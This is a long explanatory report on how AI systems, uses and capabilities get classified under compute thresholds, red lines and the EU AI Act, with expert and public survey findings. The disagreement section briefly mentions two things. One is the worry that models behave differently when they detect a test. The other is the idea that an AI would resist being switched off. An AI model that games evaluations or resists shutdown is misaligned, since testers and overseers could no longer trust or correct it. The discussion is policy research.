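# Classifying AI capabilities as acceptable or unacceptable when experts disagree on the boundary

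## What do these schemes classify, and what makes a case borderline?

An AI classification scheme is a set of rules that assigns systems, uses, capabilities or research activities to classes with different legal or practical consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses and puts heavy duties on others. The large AI companies' safety policies require extra safeguards for models that reach a stated level of ability. Some legislators want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal drafts define it differently. Under all of these schemes, somebody has to decide which side of a line a given system falls on, and qualified people often disagree.

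*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes classification as choosing some observable characteristics and assigning a system a predefined level on each. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, rates high on autonomy because it chooses its own moves, and low on impact because those moves have little effect outside the game. A missile defence system would rate high on both. These labels start to matter when a regulator attaches duties to them.

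### Four things a scheme can classify

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should not regulate "AI" as such, since the word covers game-playing programs and self-driving cars alike. He proposed that they look at how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Current schemes and proposals work with a slightly wider set of objects:

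- A capability is something an AI model is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it for that.
- A use is the purpose and setting in which someone applies the system.
- A resource is an input to the system, above all the computing power spent on training it.
- A research activity is a piece of scientific or engineering work, such as an experiment, whatever tools the researchers choose.

Suppose a university lab builds a program that designs proteins, which are chains of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what they do in the body. A user names a target, and the program proposes proteins that should stick to it. The lab wants to design better vaccines, but someone else might use the program to design a more dangerous toxin. Training the program took 10^22 arithmetic operations, which is modest compared with training a chatbot.

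Some schemes classify a model by a resource, the amount of computation used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, quoted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations and set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* gives that lower threshold as 10^23. The lab's program is below both. If its training run had been a hundred times longer, the lab would have had to report it, even if the program designed proteins no better. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* put one existing protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at six times the biological threshold. President Trump has since revoked the order. The thresholds now in law are 10^25 in the EU and, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes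 Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Even the longer training run would fall below all of them.

If the rule concerns uses, the size of the training run is irrelevant. The same program could design a vaccine, which is acceptable, or a weapon, which is not. Such a rule is difficult to apply because a use depends on somebody's intention. Soon after the AI Act was adopted, Halstead thought biological tools were unlikely to count as high-risk, because that class depends on what developers intend a system for, and no developer intends a weapon. The Act's list of high-risk areas also omitted weapons capability.

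Capability rules give yet another result, which depends on whose ability counts. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), covers a model that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors trying to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. The lab's program falls below the threshold because its user must be able to code and know some biology, so a novice gets little from it. Connecting it to a general-purpose chatbot that runs it on a plain-language request may put it above the threshold. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle such tools, suggests that the leading models can already lower barriers to protein design by finding the information, picking the tool and operating it.

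Even then, designing a protein is far from designing a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a progression from predicting a structure, to designing a working protein, to constructing an organism with hazardous properties, and treats each step as a separate technical achievement. A rule against "biological design" would forbid the lab's program, but a rule that covers only the steps near the end would allow it.

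A research rule applies to the work, whatever program the lab uses. The US government's AI Action Plan, as the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* paraphrases it, calls for federally funded institutions to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. Under this rule, the lab may run its program but may not send the results to a supplier that does no screening. The same restriction would apply if a student had worked out the sequence by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends mandatory human authorisation for high-risk experiments in laboratories run by AI.

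People also disagree about which object to classify. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because it did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments". A year later he signed a law that, as Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* explains, picks out models by computing power, like the vetoed bill, though it mainly requires disclosure. Schuett found no object that works well alone. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical things, but only the robot needs much regulation. He preferred to combine elements. For example, a rule on police use of facial recognition could cover only systems trained on labelled examples, which combines how a system is used with how it is made.

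### How schemes draw the line

A list-based scheme names the items it covers. Anyone can look up whether an item is on the list, which helps small developers without lawyers. Such schemes usually fail by missing what their drafters did not foresee. EU legislators had to add two prohibitions to the AI Act in 2026, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records.

Tiered schemes rank their classes and give each one stricter duties than the class below, so that the burden roughly follows the risk. RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did this for 57 advanced biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* places 13 in the Red tier and 15 in Amber, where each tool needs an individual follow-up assessment, which leaves 29 below Amber. Tiers tend to work poorly for cases near a boundary. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index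 AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warned that rigid categories miss cases where capabilities combine in new ways, as with the protein program and the chatbot. RAND is now building a version that it can update continuously.

Many tiers begin at a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. US law, for example, treats a bank with $250 billion in assets as systemically important. Thresholds are predictable and easy to apply. But most risks vary continuously, so two nearly identical models on opposite sides of a threshold can have very different duties.

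Computing power is an easily measured proxy for the property of real concern. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to prepare, and the operator of a data centre may be able to check it. Test results come only after training, and evidence of actual harm comes later still. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts training compute, which is reliable to measure but may track risk poorly, with statistics on how people use a model, which track risk well but are hard to collect.

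A proxy typically fails by drifting away from the capability it stands for. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing power when it runs, by trying many answers or reasoning at length. The second model has the same ability but stays under every general-purpose threshold. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. A threshold can also become too broad. The EU's dates from 2023 and was meant for exceptional models, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon cross it, so it was about to cover ordinary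 models too.

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards they offer. Its purpose is to rule out bargaining, so it is important to draw it in the right place. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality as criteria for a good red line, but acknowledges that some popular candidates fall short. For example, "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is unclear because what counts as advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

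Finally, general standards, such as "unacceptable risk", and catch-all clauses extend a scheme to items that nobody has named. They handle new kinds of item best, but they are vague, so a company may learn only afterwards that the clause covers it. Drafters therefore often pair one with a firmer rule. The US chip rule of November 2026 sets a numerical limit on how much computing power a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* notes that officials may also require a licence by informing a supplier that they see an unacceptable risk of particular items ending up in a data centre over that limit.

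### Why a case ends up on the border

A case is borderline if informed people applying the same scheme in good faith could classify it differently. The protein program can become borderline in three ways, which need different remedies.

A case can be borderline because a scheme's wording is vague. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons. It is unclear whether a model that saves a chemistry student two weeks in the library meets that description. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. Basic terms can also be unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) shows how an unclear boundary between a "model" and a "system" can put duties on the wrong party, or on nobody. For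 example, it may be unclear whether a lab is responsible only for its model or also for a chatbot that someone else attached to it.

A case can be borderline because evidence is missing, even when the rule is clear. For example, a rule might forbid any program able to design a virus more transmissible than those in nature, but nobody knows whether a lab's program can do so. Finding out could mean making the virus, which Halstead considers too dangerous and too costly. Missing simpler information has a similar effect. In Aiken's survey experiments, people's classifications varied more when the description of a system left out its specific use.

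People may also agree on the meaning and the facts but disagree because they weigh the outcomes differently. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes RAND recommendations to protect biological tools and datasets that are also used in some of the most exciting medical advances. Biologists can disagree about whether faster vaccines justify a small chance of catastrophe, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

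A rough way to tell the sources of disagreement apart is to ask what would settle the dispute. If an agreed definition would settle it, the problem is vagueness, and drafters can work on it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests marking what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. If a test result would settle it, the problem is a lack of evidence. If neither would, someone with the authority to choose between values has to decide. Real disputes usually mix all of these, and people sometimes argue about definitions when they actually disagree about how much risk to accept.

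### Two ways of being wrong

Lawyers would call a scheme under-inclusive if it permits capabilities it should forbid, and over-inclusive if it forbids capabilities it should permit.

The two errors usually trade off, because the evidence for dangerous and harmless items overlaps. Imagine 100 protein programs, 10 of them truly dangerous, and a test that scores each from 0 to 10. Dangerous programs tend to score higher, but not always. The regulator forbids everything at or above some score. The numbers here are invented:

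| Forbid at or above | Dangerous programs permitted | Harmless programs forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 45 |

Lowering the line forbids more dangerous programs but also more harmless ones, and no line eliminates both kinds of error. The best line depends on how bad each error is. If permitting one dangerous program is *w* times as bad as forbidding one harmless program, the weighted error total is 4*w* + 5 with the line at a score of 7, *w* + 20 at 5, and 45 at 3. The line at 7 has the lowest total when *w* is below 5, the line at 5 when *w* is between 5 and 25, and the line at 3 when *w* is above 25. Two regulators with identical test results can therefore draw different lines without either making a mistake, if they weigh the errors differently.

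Designers of real schemes face the same choice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that setting a compute threshold below the level of the most advanced models is the most cautious option but may create unnecessary regulatory burdens.

The trade-off holds only for a given quality of evidence. A better test separates the two groups better and can reduce both errors, while a bad proxy can increase both. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that technical proxies can over-regulate benign uses and open loopholes.

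Wrongly allowing a capability and wrongly banning one also differ in how easy they are to notice and undo. Nobody can recall a program once it is online for anyone to download, and Zakaria found that over 60% of the tools in the index's top tier were open source. A wrongful ban can be lifted, but its harm is harder to see because there is no record of, for example, the vaccines that researchers would have designed without it.

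## What do experts disagree about?

Regulators with the same test results, or experts who have read the same papers, can draw different lines. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists, of whom 166 took part. They sent 268 of the invitations to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the other 111 to AI researchers outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), where 1 means "somewhat agree". Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 for each of the first statements to about 113 for the last.

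### What the survey found

The experts agreed most about how thresholds should work in general. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a system has crossed one (mean 1.56) and governments to be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes (1.13). They thought a company that crosses any threshold should say so publicly (0.81), and that one that crosses a capability threshold should tell an independent public body (1.16).

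They agreed much less about what a particular threshold should look like:

| Topic | Statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Some thresholds should use it | 0.28 |
| | It should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| | It should not decide alone whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Justifying a risk threshold | Base it on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Base it on thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
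| | Base it on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Base it on risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Number of risk thresholds | One, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| | Two tiers | 0.02 |
| | More than two tiers | 0.50 |
| After a breach | Pause if a capability threshold is crossed and adequate safeguards are lacking | 0.83 |
| | Do not treat risk thresholds as strict decision rules | 0.00 |

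A mean near zero can come from two opposed camps or from many people without a firm view. Even the statement with the widest spread of answers among the 98, that some thresholds should use training compute, did not split the experts into opposed camps. Its standard deviation was 0.97, compared with about 1.4 if answers had been spread evenly over all five options and 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. Many experts had no opinion on the number of tiers. The proposal for at least two compute tiers drew more "I don't know" answers than any other statement (13.7%), and 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

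Experts also disagree less about compute thresholds when the purpose of the threshold is clear. Few would use compute alone to decide what is unacceptable, but many would use it to choose which models to examine. Private-sector participants leaned against even this second use (−0.17), while other participants leaned in favour (0.79). This may be because companies would bear the cost of the scrutiny, or because they know best how loosely compute tracks ability, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation, in which 26 of 45 participants wanted compute thresholds combined with other kinds, three thought compute sufficient on its own, and four strongly opposed using it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* reports that researchers are divided in much the same way in print.

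The experts wanted thresholds to rest on explicit arguments (1.42), but no way of justifying a risk threshold scored above 0.63. They mildly favoured borrowing thresholds from other industries, but also mildly agreed that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same disagreement at a meeting of regulators, AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The US aviation regulator allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants said that AI is too new and too general for such a number, because nobody has enough data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it started discussing thresholds.

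The experts agreed that a company should pause if it crosses a red line (1.27), but this is close to true by definition, since no safeguard can excuse crossing one. Capability thresholds leave more room for disagreement because safeguards might be enough. The experts gave only weak support to using these thresholds to decide whether development should pause (0.50), and responses to this statement had the second-widest spread.

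The paper calls its results "suggestive rather than authoritative". The sample was small and unevenly divided between sectors. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, so its questions may have implied that they are. Some wording was also ambiguous. "Thresholds should be future-proof" was among the five most popular statements (1.47), but it could mean that new technology will not make a threshold obsolete or that officials should update it often. The answers are also two years old, and some experts may think differently about compute now that the EU's threshold is about to cover ordinary models.

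### Naming what is unacceptable

In September 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that asks governments to agree on enforceable limits to AI and was timed for the UN General Assembly. The Future Society then held a closed session at its Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises what 76 experts from 16 countries said there. They included officials, academics, campaigners and staff of leading AI companies.

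The participants identified seven areas of unacceptable risk:

- large-scale manipulation, including harm to children
- loss of human control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Participants broadly agreed that working through existing laws and coalitions is more realistic than waiting for a treaty, and there was strong support for independent tests before a model's release. But The Future Society notes that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus". It gives no vote counts, so a line with "notable support" may have had many opponents. The organisers had campaigned for red lines and asked participants to name risks that nobody should ever permit, which left little room for people who doubt the use of red lines at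 all.

Participants began to disagree when they tried to turn an area of concern into a rule. They wanted to forbid systems that manipulate people, but could not easily define "material" manipulation or say how anyone would prove that a system caused psychological harm. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others feared that broad bans would violate children's freedom of expression or keep them from learning to live with AI. Participants noted that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other systems, so any limit on AI that improves itself would look arbitrary. Some wanted to pursue limits on autonomous weapons through the UN, but others expected undemocratic member states to block or dilute them.

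Even the most widely shared prohibition is hard to define precisely. One proposed red line would stop AI systems from generating protein sequences that "could be used" to make biological weapons. Read literally, this might forbid much of what the university lab's protein program does, including work on vaccines.

### Does the public split on the same cases?

Researchers have asked lay people far more often about uses of AI than about capabilities or thresholds. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, recruited 197 people online and showed each five uses. About half judged AI systems that take over a job, and the rest judged health tools for personal use. For each use, participants said whether anyone should develop it, why, and what would change their minds.

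Of the 100 people who judged jobs, 83 wanted someone to develop an AI for IT support, 63 an AI telemarketer, 58 an AI that decides who qualifies for government benefits, 52 an AI lawyer and only 38 an AI elementary school teacher. The health tools were more popular, with support ranging from 93% for a nutrition planner to 67% for a system that gives medical advice. Support tended to fall as the risk level under the EU AI Act rose, so on health, at least, these lay people ranked the uses roughly as the EU's legislators did.

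In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to each rate 12 of 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also marked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating (6.01), and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons had the lowest (1.31). The five qualities participants marked accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings.

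That figure makes the public look more united than it is, because averaging removes individual disagreement. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Participants also rated the qualities just before they rated acceptability, so some may have matched one answer to the other. Under a stricter measure that gave equal weight to people on both sides, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

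None of these studies put the same cases to specialists and the public, so any comparison is rough. The two groups agree on the most extreme case, since Athens participants also wanted an international ban on AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. Both are divided over AI in children's education, whether the question is about an AI schoolteacher or access to AI tutoring. But lay people also split over an AI lawyer, and none of the seven Athens areas covers job losses. Specialists argue about training compute and self-improving AI, which neither research team asked the public about.

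### Five kinds of disagreement

Some of these disputes are about what present models can do. Whether a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen is a factual question, and controlled studies that compare people with and without the chatbot can do much to answer it. But experts in the threshold survey strongly agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), and Anthropic has struggled to determine confidently whether a model passes its lower biological threshold. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run. More and better testing would settle many of these disputes, but not all.

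Other disputes are about forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. But researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that academics had not seen the recent progress from the inside, and sceptics said that companies exaggerate to please investors.

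Time can settle disagreements about forecasts if people say in advance what would change their minds. In 22 of the interviews, researchers discussed such evidence, including AI that writes thousands of lines of correct code, works alone on a 40-hour project or discovers new algorithms. AI has since passed some of these milestones, and a second round of interviews would show whether the sceptics have changed their minds. The sample was small and not random, so it shows the range of views better than how common each one is. Regulators have to act before the evidence is complete. One interviewee pointed out that a red line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late is useless.

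Forecasts may also differ because experts know different arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Reading and discussion could bring some forecasts closer together without new evidence.

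Some disputes depend on what words mean, including "red line". In the threshold survey, it meant a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable, and experts supported having such lines (1.01). Field and colleagues defined it for their interviewees as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and the interviewees were divided on whether such lines are a good idea. At Athens, a red line could also apply to a use, such as having an AI decide criminal sentences. A person could consistently support one of these and oppose another, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

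Agreeing on a definition can end a dispute like this, but some subjects are easier to define than others. Experts interviewed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought thresholds might work better for weapons than for bias. However, as one of Field's interviewees explained, the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the danger people wanted to prevent.

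Private-sector participants in the threshold survey were much less keen than others to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Overall, the experts' agreement that conflicts of interest can influence where thresholds are set was among the strongest in the survey (1.54). They also thought companies may downplay risks to stay below the thresholds (1.44), and they favored checks by accredited outsiders (1.28) over checks by the companies themselves (0.79).

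Another result from the same company does little to settle a dispute about trust. It would help more if an independent team repeated the test with full access to the model, or if companies built up a record of reporting bad news about their own products. Several experts in *Effective Mitigations* doubted that companies facing competition would stop development after a breach, and only a company's behaviour after a real breach can show whether they are right. Athens participants also worried about models that behave differently when they detect a test, which could mislead even an honest, independent tester.

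Finally, some disputes are about values, and better tests may not resolve them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing the protein program would save 2,000 lives a year through better vaccines but carry some yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 10 million people. One expert counts every expected death equally, so she would release the program if that chance is below 1 in 5,000. Another counts deaths in a catastrophe three times as heavily, so he would release it only if the chance is below 1 in 15,000.

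Before testing, estimates of the chance might range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Testing is worth doing because a result near either end would lead the two experts to agree. But if the true figure is 1 in 10,000, they will disagree however precisely anyone measures it. Participants in the OECD session similarly described thresholds as "laden with value judgements", which a precise-looking probability can hide.

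Experts may disagree more about the benefits of AI uses than about their risks. For each use, Eriksson and colleagues compared the people who found it acceptable with those who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). If specialists are like the public in this respect, studies of benefits might change more minds than safety tests.

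Some people object to uses of AI on principle. Mun and colleagues sorted participants' reasons into those that weigh costs and benefits and those that appeal to a rule, such as "human interaction is better". Participants appealed to rules most often in the two least popular cases, the AI schoolteacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%). A study showing that the AI teaches well would not answer an objection based on such a rule.

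Few people said that nothing would change their minds (7% of answers). For the job-replacing systems, participants named effects on society (45%) about as often as how well the system works (43%) as something that would change their minds. One supporter of the AI schoolteacher would have turned against it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. People do not always act on what they say in surveys, but a condition on how a system is used might win over some opponents whom no test result would. For example, a rule could let schools use an AI tutor only if they keep their teachers.

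## How does the EU AI Act separate prohibited, high-risk and other uses?

The EU AI Act attaches conditions to many uses of AI. It sorts most systems by what people use them for and where, so the same software can be lawful in one setting and forbidden in another.

To classify a system, a company has to answer several questions in order. Does the system count as AI? Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? Does Article 6 make the system high-risk, either because it belongs to a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III? If its use is listed, does an exception apply? If the system is neither prohibited nor high-risk, the company has few or no duties under the Act. The Act also applies a separate capability test to large general-purpose models.

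The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, has to decide first which category the system falls into. National authorities can check that decision later. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

For example, an employer gives a job description and 300 CVs to a program that ranks job applicants. The program returns an ordered list with a score for each candidate. A recruiter reads the list and decides whom to interview.

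### Prohibited practices

The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience follows a rule a person wrote, so the Act normally doesn't cover it. The ranking program learned from past hiring decisions what a promising CV looks like, so the Act covers it.

The next step is Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page by the EU's executive body, lists nine prohibited practices:

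- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race or religion
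- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Each has a longer legal definition, often with exceptions. Ranking applicants by their CVs is not on the list, so the program passes this step. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

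Most of these prohibitions are red lines, because no safeguard makes the practice lawful. The newest one, on sexual images, depends partly on safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced it, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

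In the EU, a provider may sell an image generator capable of undressing a photograph of a real person only if it has filters that reliably block such requests and keep up with the state of the art. If a company gets around the filters to make such an image, that company breaks the rule, and the provider has to correct the weakness once someone reports it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) points out that capability alone does not trigger the prohibition. Disputes about a general image tool will therefore mostly be about whether its filters are good enough. William Fry doubts that a provider could comply through contract terms alone.

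### Two routes into the high-risk class

High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, write detailed technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to which systems count as high-risk, with long lists of examples. It came out on 19 May, and the consultation on it closed in June. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) was still citing the draft on 12 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

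Under the product route, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices, toys and lifts are typical products. The ranking program is neither such a product nor a safety component of one, so it does not become high-risk by this route.

Disputes on the product route tend to concern what counts as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the draft's example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The provider may call it an energy-saving feature, but it is a safety component because a failure could cause a fire or explosion or release carbon monoxide. Most smart-home devices are outside the class because a failure would cause only discomfort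 or a higher bill.

In July, after the draft came out, the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation or convenience is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas software would presumably still count as one. The change shifts the argument from how the provider describes the software to what happens when it fails, which engineers can test.

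Product law sometimes lets a company check its own product if it follows official technical standards. Some manufacturers wanted such products to fall outside the high-risk class, but the Commission rejected this reading in the draft. Under the July amendments, these manufacturers may keep checking their own products if they also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. The system still counts as high-risk.

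Annex III covers stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses it names in each area count, though the Commission has the power to amend the list. Under employment, it names recruitment and selection, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates, all of which the ranking program does.

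What matters here is the purpose that the provider intends, as its instructions, sales materials and technical documents describe it. Several defences that a provider might try do not work, according to the European Commission:

- A recruiter makes the final decision. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, so it does not change the class. Human oversight is in any case something the Act requires of high-risk systems.
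- The terms of service exclude recruitment. This fails if the company's examples or product positioning promote that use anyway.
- The product is a general-purpose assistant. If its materials present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as intended for those too.

An employer can also become a provider, and take on a provider's duties, without writing any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds an agent on a general-purpose tool to sift CVs.

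### The exit in Article 6(3)

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples are from the European Commission's draft:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for example by pointing out contradictions in a completed report.
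- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. It might show that a teacher has graded inconsistently.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that an official needs to decide on a benefit claim.

The ranking program meets none of them. Scoring or ranking people's applications involves a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. The program runs before the recruiter has assessed anyone, so it cannot be improving or reviewing a finished assessment. It also goes beyond preparatory work, because it evaluates each individual case instead of supplying general information.

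Even if the program met a condition, it could not use the exemption, because a system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Scoring how well an applicant suits a job is a clear case. Merely handling personal data is not enough. A system that groups people by age or height does not necessarily profile them, since it may not be drawing any conclusion about them.

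No authority approves the exit in advance. The provider assesses its own system, writes the assessment down before the system goes on the market and registers the system in an EU database. Suppose a provider sells a tool that checks whether applicants for a legal post are on the bar association's register, which is one of the draft's examples of a system that may leave the class. Its assessment has to cover four points:

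1. The intended purpose: to confirm that applicants hold the professional membership they claim.
2. Why the system would otherwise be high-risk: employers use it in recruitment, which is on the Annex III list.
3. Which condition applies and why: the task is narrow and procedural, because the tool only answers "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and passes any problem to a person.
4. Why it does not profile anyone: it checks one fact against an official record and draws no conclusion about the applicant's ability or character.

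An authority can ask for this document at any time, and can impose a fine if it finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. The July amendments kept the duty to register but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the entry, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not its reasoning.

### Changing one feature at a time

Small changes to the ranking program can move it to another class. Most rows below follow examples in the draft:

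| Version of the program | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants for an employer | High-risk | It evaluates candidates, and profiling closes the exit |
| Also infers nervousness from video interviews | Prohibited | It reads emotions from biometric data in a workplace setting |
| Infers enthusiasm from the text of cover letters instead | High-risk | Typed text is not biometric data, but the program still evaluates candidates |
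| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the result | Not high-risk | The jobseeker controls it, outside the selection process |
| Copies CV details into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It organises information without assessing anyone |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | It reviews decisions that people have already made |
| Does the same but evaluates individual recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
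| Ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers of an online platform | High-risk | Its ranking affects who gets work |

The classification in the video row depends on whether a job interview counts as a "workplace". In separate 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission said the word covers candidates during hiring.

The fourth row shows that classification can depend on who controls the system. An employer and a jobseeker may use the same calculation to match people to jobs. If it wrongly treats women as uninterested in engineering jobs, a woman will miss the same vacancies even if she runs it herself. The European Commission accepts that a tool she runs herself may indirectly affect her chances, but does not class it as high-risk because it is not part of the employer's selection. By contrast, an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk.

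Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a program into parts. A tool that copies CV details into a database is exempt by itself, but if it feeds a second tool that ranks the applicants, the two count as one high-risk system.

Some versions are still hard to classify. The draft exempts the searchable database but treats as high-risk a tool that searches job sites and produces a shortlist. A database that sorts results by relevance is somewhere between the two. It is probably high-risk, since the Commission thinks that ranking input data involves a value judgement, but a provider could reply that the recruiter chose the search terms. The draft also describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, so the slip does not change the class, but it suggests that the conditions overlap.

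### Emotion recognition: one technology in two classes

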